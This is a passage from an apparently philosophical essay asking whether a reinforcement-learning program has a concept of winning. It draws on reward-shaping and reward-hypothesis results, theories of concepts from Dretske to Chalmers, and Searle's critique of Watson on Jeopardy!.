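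Ng and his co-authors also proved that, apart from multiplying the rewards by a positive number, adding potential-based bonuses is the only change that is safe in every environment. Any other bonus will make a worse policy look best in some environment, so a designer who uses one has to know something about the particular game. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the guarantee to games with several learners, where the bonuses preserve the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player can do better by changing only their own policy.

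Shaping doesn't change the best policy, but it lowers the value of each state by that state's potential. Klassen points out that the ideal potential for fast learning would be the value function of the best policy. With that potential, every state has a value of 0 under perfect play. The program would still play perfectly, but anyone who read its values as its chances of winning would think every position was even.

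### What perfect play reveals about the reward

Suppose somebody watches a program play perfectly and wants to work out what reward it was trained on. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much the best policy reveals. Their result amounts to a recipe for every reward function that has the same best moves. Choose any number Ψ for each unfinished position, and 0 for each finished one. Then give each best move whatever reward makes

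reward + γ × Ψ(next state) = Ψ(current state)

and give every other move less than that. (Where chance plays a part, this has to hold on average.)

The simplest choice is to set Ψ to 0 everywhere. Each best move then earns 0, and every other move earns a negative number, say −1. This reward function doesn't refer to three in a row or to how the game ended. A trainer could apply it from a printed list of the best moves without knowing that the game has winners. The best policy is still the same as when a win earns +1, so no one could tell from perfect play which of the two rewards the trainer used.

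The recipe assumes that the environment stays the same, and for a game-playing program the environment includes the opponent's habits. Suppose that after a certain move the opponent replies on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A trainer could send 0 in both cases, or +10 for a reply on the left and −10 for one on the right. Both reward functions average 0 for that move, so the best policies are the same. Against a new opponent who always replies on the left, the second reward function makes the move very attractive, because it now earns +10 every time. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function inferred from behaviour in one environment may be almost completely unconstrained wherever a new environment works differently.

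One can learn more from which gambles a system prefers. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1 for a win, draw and loss, a sure draw is as good as an even chance of winning or losing. The same is true with −1, −2 and −3, since the average of −1 and −3 is −2. Football leagues award 3, 1 and 0 points, which makes the gamble worth 1.5 and the draw only 1. All three scales rank the results in the same order, but the football scale favours riskier play. Preferences among gambles over whole games fix the rewards up to shaping (which must give every starting position the same potential), multiplication by a positive number, and changes to situations that can never arise. They determine how much better a win is than a draw, relative to how much better a draw is than a loss, but they don't require any result to have a positive reward.

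### The reward hypothesis

Many rewards can fit one goal, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that every goal has at least one reward that fits it. His *reward hypothesis* is that we can understand any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of some reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out what has to be true of a goal for this to work. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

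1. Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if a win is at least as good as a draw and a draw at least as good as a loss, then a win is at least as good as a loss.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C.
4. Continuity: if a draw ranks between a win and a loss, then some gamble between winning and losing is exactly as good as a sure draw.
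5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which depends only on that event.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theory of rational choice. They guarantee that one can give each whole history a number, its utility, and rank gambles by their average utility. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the ranking unchanged, so −1, −2 and −3 work as well as +1, 0 and −1. The reward for each event could then be the change in utility it brings, but calculating that might require remembering everything that had happened so far. The fifth condition removes that requirement. Bowling and colleagues' theorem also sets the utility of the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, at 0, after which one can only multiply the utilities by a positive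 number. That explains the trouble with negative rewards and delay, because lowering the reward for a win to −1 makes winning worse than having no result.

Some ordinary goals in games break these conditions. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of a goal with a limit attached, and the same pattern can arise in chess. A player might want to win as often as possible while losing no more than one game in five. A cautious style wins 50% of her games and loses 10%. An aggressive style wins 70% but loses 30%, which is over the limit, so she prefers the cautious one. If half her games were instead against a friend with whom she always draws, she would lose 5% overall with the cautious style and 15% with the aggressive one. Both are within the limit, and the aggressive style wins more, so she would now prefer it. Adding the same draws to both styles reverses her preference, which violates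 independence. No fixed set of numbers for wins, draws and losses could reproduce her choices.

This player seems to have a goal about winning that a single reward can't capture. A defender of the hypothesis might say that she is irrational and doesn't really have a coherent goal, but she can state her goal in one sentence and check at the end of the season whether she met it.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue more broadly that writing down a reward function forces the goal to meet all five conditions, and that whoever writes one should ask each time whether that is appropriate. They particularly doubt completeness. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some values are incomparable, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* asks how one could measure a walk on the beach and breakfast in the same currency. A chess player might be unable to rank a brilliant loss against a dull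 win. She need not think them equally good either, since she might still not prefer the win if it were slightly less dull. A reward function cannot express this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The paper doesn't reject the hypothesis, and even says that it hardly deserves to be called a dogma, but it recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals.

This criticism applies more to players than to winning. The rules of chess rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, regardless of how brilliantly the game was played. So a reward can specify winning while leaving out other things people want from a game.

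### A task that no reward on states can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which sets of policies a reward can single out. They considered rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, and proved that there are tasks that no such reward can specify.

One of their examples needs only two states and two actions. A robot is in either a left room or a right room, each with a red button and a green button, and pressing either button takes it to the other room. Its task is to press red in one room and green in the other, and it doesn't matter which way round. If a reward function makes both acceptable policies best, then red and green must be equally good in the left room, because one policy presses red there and the other presses green. The same is true in the right room. Pressing red in both rooms is therefore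 also a best policy, although it fails the task.

The reward fails because what the robot should do in one room depends on what it does in the other. If the state also records which button the robot pressed last, the trainer can solve this by sending +1 whenever the robot presses the other colour. In Bowling and colleagues' terms, the original task violates the fifth condition. The trainer could also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that this can characterise any set of policies that don't involve chance, although Bowling and colleagues note that it means giving up at least one of the conditions.

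Abel, Dabney and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They also gave an efficient procedure for finding a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or establishing that none exists. A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward function that works in all of them. So a designer may have to write a new reward function for a new game, where a person learning it would simply ask what counts as winning.

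### Boards that do not settle who has won

Winning can depend on the past. Two children playing noughts and crosses might fail to notice a completed line and carry on until there are crosses along the top row, noughts along the bottom row, and one of each in the middle row. Either child could have completed a line first, so the board alone doesn't show who won.

Several chess rules make the result depend on more than the arrangement of pieces. A player can claim a draw when the same position comes up for the third time, so the same arrangement may belong to a game in progress or to a drawn one. A player who runs out of time normally loses, even with a large advantage on the board. In official tournaments, a player who makes a second illegal move also normally loses. Two boards could therefore look identical even though White had won one game and lost the other.

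A reward attached only to the arrangement of pieces would be wrong in some of these games, so the state also includes any history the rules depend on. Here that means the earlier positions, the time on both clocks and a count of illegal moves. Klassen's slides describe a simple case in which an agent has to collect numbered flags in order. The agent's location doesn't show which flags it already has, so the designers added that information to the state.

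The reward can still be defined on the state if the state includes some of the past. But someone has to decide which parts to record, which requires knowing what affects winning. The learner therefore receives a description that a person has already organised around the win condition.

### Goals that shape the state description

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that this dependence on goals is a general feature of how people and animals represent the world. In the usual approach, the designer of a chess program specifies the state and the reward separately and in advance. The paper suggests that in living creatures both come from the goal. For example, someone crossing a busy road attends to the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi looks for a free one.

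They define a goal, much as Bowling and colleagues do, as a ranking of possible courses of experience and of the probabilities of having them. Experiences that the goal ranks equally belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek *telos*, meaning end. In their example, six routes lead from your home to the park. If you only want to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café belong to one telic state and the rest to another.

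This idea comes from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the 7th century, who held that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. For example, objects count as cups because we can drink from them. In games, this would explain why a checkmate and a win on time belong together even though the boards look nothing alike, because both are equally good for someone who wants to win. A player who wanted to win only by checkmate would group them separately.

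The proposal fits the human concept of winning better than a fixed list of board positions does. But a player who wanted to lose would sort finished games into the same three groups and rank them in the opposite order, so the grouping alone doesn't identify the wins. The authors offer their theory as a framework with testable predictions. For instance, they expect agents built this way to learn faster than ordinary reward-driven ones when they must visit several places in order, within time limits, before getting food.

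### Reaching an exit

The mathematics of states, moves and rewards applies just as well where there is no game. One experiment in Klassen's slides uses a square grid with the start in one corner and a goal in the opposite corner. Every step earns a reward of −1, and nothing in the grid earns a positive reward. The agent learns to reach the goal quickly because that stops the penalties. Abel, Dabney and colleagues use a four-by-three grid in which entering a square with a flag earns +1 and entering a square with a fire earns −1. The floor is slippery, so 35% of the time the agent moves sideways from the direction it chose. An agent that reaches the flag hasn't beaten anyone, though people might say that it wins.

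When a program learns noughts and crosses against an opponent with fixed habits, the opponent plays the same mathematical role as the slippery floor. Both are represented as probabilities of the next state. The reward function doesn't specify whether those probabilities come from a slippery floor or from someone trying to stop the program from winning.

When both sides learn, each has its own reward function, and whether they compete depends on how the two functions are related. In the usual set-up, a line of three crosses earns X +1 and O −1, so O learns to block. If the trainer leaves X's reward function unchanged but gives O the same rewards as X, O will learn to let X complete a line, and the game becomes cooperative, with no loser.

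## What a system must do to have a concept

An O that learns to help X complete a line uses the same learning rule and the same kind of table as an O that learns to block X. Whether either table contains a concept of winning depends on what having a concept involves, and philosophers disagree about that. Most of them were thinking about people and animals, but their theories also have implications for the trained noughts-and-crosses learner.

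### States with a job to do

An inner state can accompany winning without meaning "I am winning", as a chess player's quickened pulse may do. In the 1980s, Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed theories on which the meaning of an inner state depends on its function. For Dretske, a state means that something is the case if its function is to carry that information. For Millikan, the meaning depends on what has to be true for the parts of the system that use the state to work in the normal way. A state gets its function from its history. Natural selection may have kept the state, or learning may have put it in control of a movement, because of what it tracked.

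The main argument for these theories is that they allow for mistakes. A state can fail to perform its function and still have that function, just as a diseased heart can fail to pump blood even though that is still its function. If a state meant whatever caused it, it could never be wrong.

Dretske also described a case in which the job is hard to determine. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, following the field takes them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to the surface. The magnets are then wrong if they represent the direction of oxygen-free water, but not if they represent the direction of the local field.

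The learner raises the same difficulty. In training, three crosses in a row, a win by the trainer's test and a reward of +1 always occur together, so X's high number for a move could be about any of them. A faulty trainer that also sent +1 for draws would separate them. The numbers for moves that lead to a draw would rise towards those for winning moves. They would then be accurate estimates of return but not of winning, and the learning rule and the rule for picking moves would still be working normally. This suggests that the numbers are about return. The pattern of marks only determines which row the program looks up, so on this reading the learner represents expected reward but not winning.

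One objection is that this verdict derives the job of the table's numbers from the learning rule and ignores the designer. Butlin (2021), in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, argues that the jobs of a system's parts derive from the job of the whole, and that the job of a manufactured thing is what its maker intended it to do. If the maker wanted a program that wins, the numbers' job is to lead to wins, and the faulty trainer has filled the table with errors. But Jamieson and Upadhyay trained their learners as part of a method for producing weaker opponents, so an identical table could mean something different if its maker had built it to enter a tournament. A defender of the objection might accept this, since the same word can mean different things in two languages. Even then, the table would only represent winning, and Butlin holds that a concept must also combine systematically with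 other concepts.

### "I won" and "she won"

Gareth Evans described a further condition, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). It requires that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, someone who can think "I won" and "she lost" must also be able to think "she won" and "I lost".

The argument for this requirement is that a thought has parts, and each part is an ability that the thinker can use in other thoughts. If a person could think "I won" but could never think that anybody else had won, we would have little reason to say the thought contained an idea of winning. It might be a single undivided state, more like a burst of joy.

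The learner fails this test. When X won on the diagonal, one of X's numbers rose and one of O's fell. A person would say that one event, X's win, was good for X and bad for O. In the table, the two numbers are in different rows, and erasing all of O's numbers would not change any of X's. The program also looks up rows by the whole position, so a position with one mark changed has a different row. Nothing the program has learned about completing the top line for X helps it with the same line for O.

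Elisabeth Camp has examined how strict the constraint should be, and Butlin describes her distinction between a weaker and a stronger way of meeting it. An animal that can represent a green fruit and a blue bug meets it in the weaker way if it can also represent a blue fruit, but only when it sees one. A creature that meets it in the stronger way can form the new combination without a prompt and do something useful with it. For example, a noughts-and-crosses player on the bus home might think "If she had taken the corner, she would have won".

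Camp has also argued that the constraint should cover combinations that Evans excluded as nonsense. "Caesar is a prime number" is absurd, but people can infer from it that Caesar is divisible only by himself and one. People use the same ability to understand metaphors. For example, if a hiker who turns back in a storm says "The weather won", her friends will know what she means.

Other philosophers think the constraint is too strong. *The generality of particular thought* argues against Evans's version and for a weaker one. *Conceptuality and Generality* (Duhau 2009) criticises an argument that uses the constraint to show that conceptual and perceptual states have different kinds of content. Weakening the constraint still wouldn't let the learner meet it, though, because the learner's numbers have no parts that could combine.

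A more serious objection is that a small engineering change would partly reverse the verdict. Many game programs describe each position from the point of view of the player to move, so one set of numbers works for both sides. A learner built this way would apply what it learned as X when it played O. The trainer's win condition is even more general, since one function can check any board for either player, yet hardly anyone would say that this function thinks about winning. So generality may be necessary for having a concept, but it can't be sufficient.

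### Knowing what follows from a win

Robert Brandom, developing ideas from Wilfrid Sellars, argued that having a concept means knowing what would justify applying it and what follows from applying it. On this view, called inferentialism, responding reliably to something is not enough. Brandom used examples such as a thermostat, which responds reliably to the cold, and a parrot trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot doesn't know that a red thing is coloured, or that it isn't green. Brandom described making a claim as taking on a commitment, which other people can ask the speaker to defend.

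Suppose Ann and Ben are playing noughts and crosses, and somebody says that Ann has won. A person with the concept of winning can make inferences of these kinds:

- What justifies it: Ann completed a line by legal moves, and Ben hadn't completed one earlier.
- What follows: the game is over, Ben has lost, and it is too late for him to block.
- What it rules out: the game was a draw, Ben won it, or it is still Ben's turn.
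- What to do next: stop marking squares, add one to Ann's score, and pay anybody who bet on her.

The learner makes none of these inferences. The trainer sends a separate signal when the game is over, so the learner doesn't infer this from a completed line. It also doesn't infer from X's win that O has lost, because the trainer sends O its own −1. The minimax player comes somewhat closer, because it stops searching a line of play once the win condition is met and counts a win for one side as a loss for the other.

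The learner passes value back from one move to an earlier one. A defender could call this drawing consequences, since it looks a little like reasoning that a move is good if it leads to a good move. But the calculation would be the same if the trainer rewarded marks in the corners. It is at most an inference about returns, and none of the items on the list depends on it.

Inferentialists also have trouble saying which inferences on the list a system must make to have the concept of winning. Suits held that a cheat can't win, and many people disagree with him. If every inference counts, Suits and his critics have different concepts and aren't really disagreeing about winning. If only some count, inferentialists have to say which. The answer doesn't affect the learner's case, since the learner makes none of these inferences. It matters much more for a chatbot, which can write out the whole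 list and defend each item when challenged. That ability doesn't settle whether the chatbot takes on commitments in Brandom's sense.

### Thinking you have won when you haven't

Ann draws a third cross in a row and shouts that she has won. Ben points out that he completed a column of three noughts a turn earlier, which neither of them noticed. Ann has to admit she only thought she had won.

Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that beliefs can be mistaken. He supported this in "Rational Animals" (1982) with an example about surprise. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I acquire a new belief. But if I am surprised, I also recognise that my earlier belief was false. Ann recognises the same thing about her own earlier belief when she looks at the column. If winning were just whatever made her shout,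 she couldn't make sense of Ben's objection, because she did shout.

The learner also adjusts after a bad result. Suppose the number for a move is 0.4 and the trainer sends −1. With the same step size as before, the new number is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.16. Engineers call the gap between 0.4 and −1 a "prediction error", the kind of name McDermott warned about. The program overwrites the 0.4 and keeps no record that it was too high. It would make the same change if 0.4 had been accurate until the opponent improved. If the trainer made Ann's mistake and sent +1 for a lost game, the learner would use that number in the same calculation, whereas a person could dispute the referee's decision.

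Davidson accepted that his standard denies beliefs to any creature without a language, including dogs and babies. Many people find this hard to believe. A dog that barks up one tree, sees the cat in another and runs over to it seems to have discovered that it was wrong. But one can reject Davidson's general claim about belief and keep a narrower one about winning. Players dispute results and referees overturn them, so someone who couldn't tell having won from seeming to have won would be missing much of what people use the concept for.

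### A player that seems to want to win

Daniel Dennett was less concerned with what goes on inside a system. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked how someone might predict a chess computer's moves. They could work through its program (the design stance) or trace the physical changes in its circuits (the physical stance), but both methods were already impractical against the best programs of the time. An opponent would do better to take what Dennett called the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the computer has goals such as checkmate and information about the position, and working out its most reasonable move.

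Dennett thought it a mistake to keep asking whether the chess computer really has beliefs and desires. He claimed only that we can explain and predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. Someone who prefers to talk about stored information and specified goals will do the same calculation and expect the same moves. Dennett also called the computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because it can only play chess.

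The intentional stance works well on the trained learner. Anyone who supposes that it wants to win will correctly expect it to complete a line when it can and block when it must. But Dennett recommended the stance for systems too complicated to predict in other ways, and anyone can look up the learner's next move in its table.

Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a better reason for talking about wants and thoughts. He thinks such talk is justified when it brings out patterns that a lower-level explanation would miss. This test counts in the learner's favour, because "It is after three in a row" describes in a few words a pattern that no entry in the table records.

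That description differs slightly from "it wants to win". If the rules changed so that three in a row lost, a player who wanted to win would avoid lines, but the learner would at first keep completing them. Used with care, the intentional stance therefore supports attributing a goal about lines more than a goal about winning.

Critics object that a description can be useful without being true. In *True Believers*, Dennett explains that for a realist, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person, while for an interpretationist it is more like having style. Fodor and Lepore oppose interpretationism in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*. One form of the view, sketched by Dennett, holds that strictly speaking there are no beliefs, though we can't manage without talking about them. A realist would want to find something in the learner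 that is its desire to win, but the table contains only numbers for moves.

### The queen that came out early

Dennett replied to this kind of realist with a remark by the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could then chase the queen around the board. Yet the program contained no rule that the queen should come out early, and the habit emerged from how the rest of the program worked.

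Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agrees that such descriptions can be informative, but asks where the information is. He suggests that the program might consider its weakest pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will reach the queen too soon. He also suggests that the explanation might lie partly in how its opponents play, if the program's attempts to control the centre are so poor that good opponents regularly force it to protect its knights with the queen.

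Cummins compares the second possibility to directions to his house that might mention only left and right turns and a parked car. Nobody could work out his address from the directions alone, but a person who follows them through the right streets will arrive at his door. Similarly, the program uses the learner's table to choose which square to mark next, and following the table on a noughts-and-crosses board leads to a win against an opponent who blunders. But somebody who had the table and didn't know the rules couldn't work out from it what a win was.

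Even if the programmer had written an instruction to bring out the queen early, Cummins denies that the program would believe it should. It would be executing a rule, as a rubber band stretches when pulled. He says a system believes something only if it represents it, can use that representation as a premise in reasoning, and can revise it in light of evidence. The chess program's record of where the pieces are can meet these conditions, but the learner's rule of picking the highest number doesn't. The learner's numbers come closer, since rewards revise them and the learning rule uses them to calculate other numbers, but if they were beliefs, they would be about returns.

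This seems a fairer standard than Davidson's, since it requires no language. But not everything important in a mind has to be explicit. Cummins's main point is that people, too, rely on a lot of information they don't represent. An expert repairer checks the plug without reasoning about it, and a strong chess player probably makes many moves this way. The chess player, though, can also say that she is trying to win, and reason from that.

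### Machines that use the word

Butlin asked whether systems that use language, which the learner does not, could have the concepts they would need to understand it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned to predict the next word of a text, so its job concerned words. It could often answer trivia questions, but Butlin thinks this shows only that it represented which sentences are likely. A medical triage chatbot's job would instead be to find out what is wrong with the patient. It would do this better if its inner states tracked rashes and headaches, and if it could freely combine those states to form and test guesses about the illness.

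Such a chatbot has never had a headache, and Butlin's answer to this problem relies on social externalism, the view that what a person's concept refers to can depend on how other people use the associated word. Tyler Burge's example is a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints, but his belief is still about arthritis, and he will accept correction from a doctor. Butlin argues that a chatbot can share human concepts in the same way if it adjusts its use of words to match expert usage.

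A program that coaches beginners at chess could presumably share the concept of winning by this route without ever having played. If it called stalemate a win and a pupil corrected it, it would have to change how it used the word "win". The noughts-and-crosses learner can't share the concept this way because it has no words. Its trainer corrects its moves but never how it classifies results.

This kind of concept-sharing may be too easy, however. Jackman's chess pupil, who sees no reason to want to be "the winner", uses the word as his teacher does. Butlin distinguishes what a concept refers to from the thinker's *conception*, the body of information that goes with it, so a social externalist can say that the pupil has the concept of winning but a very poor conception of it. Dummett's point then becomes one about the conception, and the interesting question about a chatbot is how much of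 the conception it has. Butlin's distinction between language models and chatbots has also become harder to apply, because developers now train language models further to give useful answers, and by his own test this can give them functions beyond predicting text.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever took a related approach in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published in 2021). They set consciousness aside and started from theories on which meaning depends partly on facts outside the speaker. They removed the assumptions that fit only human beings, then applied the theories to the outputs of AI systems. On this approach, the learner's numbers might be about winning because of how won games helped produce them. But rewards also helped produce them, which brings back the problem of the bacteria.

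Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They then argue that mental states come in networks, so a system that understands and answers questions will also have beliefs and goals. Much of the book answers arguments that ChatGPT lacks something thinking requires, such as a concept of truth, a body or the capacity for pleasure. One of their replies is that if understanding requires a concept of truth, ChatGPT must have that concept, because it plainly understands.

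Cappelen and Dever also name two mistakes people can make about the learner. A "Just an X" sceptic dismisses a system as just autocomplete, or just a table of numbers. They point out that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen and is still worth a hundred dollars. The "Performance–Existence Fallacy" is to treat poor performance as evidence that there is no mind, which would imply that most children have no minds. Likewise, losing games doesn't show that a half-trained learner lacks a concept of winning. An argument that it lacks the concept has to rest on particular things it can't do, such as inferring what follows from a win.

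Their starting point is harder to apply to the learner. Someone who sees O put a nought at the end of X's row will naturally say that O blocked it. If "blocked" implies that O was trying to prevent a win, the observation assumes what is in dispute. If it means only that the nought is in the way, we learn very little about O from it. The argument is stronger for ChatGPT, because a conversation supplies many more observations and they support one another, though an opponent can raise the same doubt about each of them.

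### What a thought log would record

Cappelen and Dever deny that studying a network's mechanisms can reveal its mental states. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful. He proposes that researchers try to build a "thought logging" system, which would take a description of a program's workings and list the program's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. His sample log begins "Goal: I win this game of chess". The program next judges, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then adopts the goal of making that move.

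A log would need to record more than which concepts are in use. The concept of winning might be active because the program aims to win, because it expects its opponent to win, or because it is supposing for the sake of argument that somebody has won. These cases would lead to very different moves.

Chalmers wants to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, so he allows for "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. The noughts-and-crosses learner would then have goals too, but they are hard to describe because "I win" and "I get the highest return" both fit everything it did in training.

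Chalmers divides the theories into those based on what brings a state about, such as Dretske's, and those based on what the state goes on to do, such as Brandom's and Dennett's. He thinks the first kind suits perception and the second suits abstract concepts such as democracy, though the second often leaves the meaning unsettled. Winning is more like democracy, since winning positions in different games have nothing visible in common. Neither approach settles whether the high numbers in the learner's table represent winning or reward, because wins and rewards both came before those numbers and picking high numbers leads to both. The numbers are not levels of confidence either. X's diagonal move was certain to win, but its number after one game was 0.4 because of the step size.

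Current methods are also weakest at producing the first line of the sample log. Researchers have read the positions of the pieces from the activity of a network trained on the board game Othello, which is something like reading its beliefs. Chalmers says it isn't obvious how to extend this to goals. He adds that disputes over what really counts as belief are partly about words, because there are several related notions of belief, and the same is probably true of disputes over what counts as a concept.

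Recent work has mostly tried to clarify what the two sides disagree about. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls those who attribute mental states to language models "inflationists" and their opponents "deflationists". It observes that most people argue about one mental capacity at a time, and that Cappelen and Dever are an exception, although even they take no position on consciousness. Arguing about one capacity at a time seems sensible for winning, because a chatbot might be excellent at the inferences about Ann and Ben but bad at noticing when it has misjudged a result.

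*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophy has assumptions about human beings built into it, but says that the two leave some questions unexplored. It discusses a doctor who accidentally says something other than what they meant. Since words can have a meaning that their speaker didn't intend, a chatbot's sentence "I won" could mean that the chatbot won even if it had no concept of winning.

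*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) notes that people have asked the same question about animals and infants. Researchers have to rely on what an infant does because it can't explain what winning is. A chatbot's explanation is less useful as evidence because it can give one whether or not it has the concept.

### Where the theories agree about the learner

Evans, Brandom and Davidson set conditions that the learner clearly fails. The verdicts under the other theories are less certain, mainly because wins and rewards always occurred together in training. "Agreed" marks the theories on which the learner has no concept of winning.

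| Theory | What having the concept of winning requires | Verdict on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Function (Dretske, Millikan) | A state whose job is to track wins | Agreed, if learning sets the job. If the designer's purpose sets it, the numbers may represent winning |
| Generality (Evans, Camp) | Being able to combine "won" with different people and situations | Agreed |
| Inference (Sellars, Brandom) | Knowing what justifies "she won" and what follows from it | Agreed |
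| Error (Davidson) | Understanding that one can think one has won and be wrong | Agreed |
| Explicit belief (Cummins) | A representation of winning that can serve as a premise and answer to evidence | Agreed |
| Shared concepts (Butlin) | A job that concerns games, ideas that combine freely, and a use of "win" that others can correct | Agreed |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Behaviour that one can usefully predict by assuming a wish to win | Passes in the ordinary game, but "wants three in a row" predicts better if the rules change |
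| Generalised attitudes (Chalmers) | States that play the part of a goal or belief about winning, with or without a mind | Has a goal of some kind, but whether it is about wins or returns is unsettled |

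## Whether reward makes winning matter to the system

A system can repeatedly reach winning positions without the wins mattering to it. In 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The philosopher John Searle responded with a *Wall Street Journal* article titled "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'".

People who agree with the headline may mean that Watson didn't understand that it had won, that it didn't care, or that it felt nothing. Each of these can be true without the others. A dog can care a great deal about getting the stick without understanding much about contests, and a tired professional may badly want to win but feel nothing after winning.

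### Watson and the Chinese room

Searle's reason came from his earlier argument about understanding in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English instruction book for manipulating them. People outside pass in strings of symbols that are questions in Chinese. By following the book, he passes out good answers, yet he understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. He summarized the point as "Symbols are not meanings" in the 2011 article, parts of which are reprinted in the blog post *Just FYI*.

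A chess version of the Chinese Room bears more directly on winning. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program written in English for a person to carry out by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that the operator need not know that strings such as "N-KB3" are moves, or that chess exists. He could therefore produce the winning move without knowing that there had been a game.

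Suppose that after each game the people outside also push in a slip marked +1, 0 or −1, and the book tells the operator how to update a table of numbers in response. His play improves, but he still doesn't know that he is winning, because the +1 is just another symbol to him. If Watson lacked understanding, a reward wouldn't have supplied it, at least not to whatever part of Watson corresponds to the operator.

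Most critics reply that it is a mistake to look for understanding in the operator. On the "systems reply", he is only a component, like a computer's processor, and the whole system may understand what he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, do everything in his head and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), compared this to Jekyll and Hyde sharing a body. Hyde carries out the process without understanding Chinese, while Jekyll is the process itself and does understand it if certain other conditions are met. The philosopher David Cole added that if someone asks the room how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers won't be Searle's. Searle's ignorance of Chinese is therefore little evidence about whether whoever is answering understands it.

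Another reply is that Searle's standard would leave us unsure whether other people understand anything. *Watson's Mistakes* (2015), a blog post, imagines an announcement after the show that Jennings had been a robot running Watson's program. It also quotes Jennings as feeling that his brain was doing "more or less the same thing" as Watson. *Watson Still Can't Think* (2011), by the philosophers Kelly and Dreyfus, quotes him calling that resemblance an illusion, so his testimony doesn't settle much.

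The replies show that the operator's ignorance doesn't prove that the system lacks understanding. Whether the system does understand depends on McCarthy's other conditions, and the noughts-and-crosses learner fails most of the conditions philosophers have proposed. Searle's argument also leads to the same conclusion about every program, whatever it can do. Watson, for example, had software that estimated its chance of winning the match and used the estimate to decide how much to bet. Anyone asking what concept of winning Watson had, if any, would want to examine that software, but if Searle's argument is right, the results couldn't change the answer.

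### Not giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "just don't give a damn". Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI* explain that, for Haugeland, a computer has no sense of a self that experience could enlarge or diminish. He thought this limits what it can understand, because some stories make sense only to someone who knows what guilt or embarrassment is like. A translator who missed the embarrassment would get the words wrong. This complaint is separate from Searle's Chinese room argument. Haugeland thought Searle's failure to understand Chinese in the room was irrelevant, because Searle was only the implementer.

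Kelly and Dreyfus applied this complaint to Watson's most famous mistake. A clue in the category "U.S. Cities" asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and its second largest for a battle. Jennings and Rutter answered Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. It had learned in training that the category is a weak guide to the type of answer, because a clue about Rochester in the same category might have the Erie Canal as its answer. So it gave little weight to the fact that Toronto isn't in the United States. People see at once that the mismatch with the category rules out Toronto but not the Erie Canal. Kelly and Dreyfus say people can do this because things matter to them.

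*Watson's Mistakes* points out in Watson's defence that its confidence in Toronto was only 14%, against 11% for Chicago. A more serious objection is that a current chatbot would very probably answer Chicago, and few people would conclude that it had begun to care. It seems that a system can get better at seeing what is relevant even if nothing matters to it. Kelly and Dreyfus could say that the chatbot still relies on past frequencies, only far more of them, but then they couldn't use mistakes as evidence.

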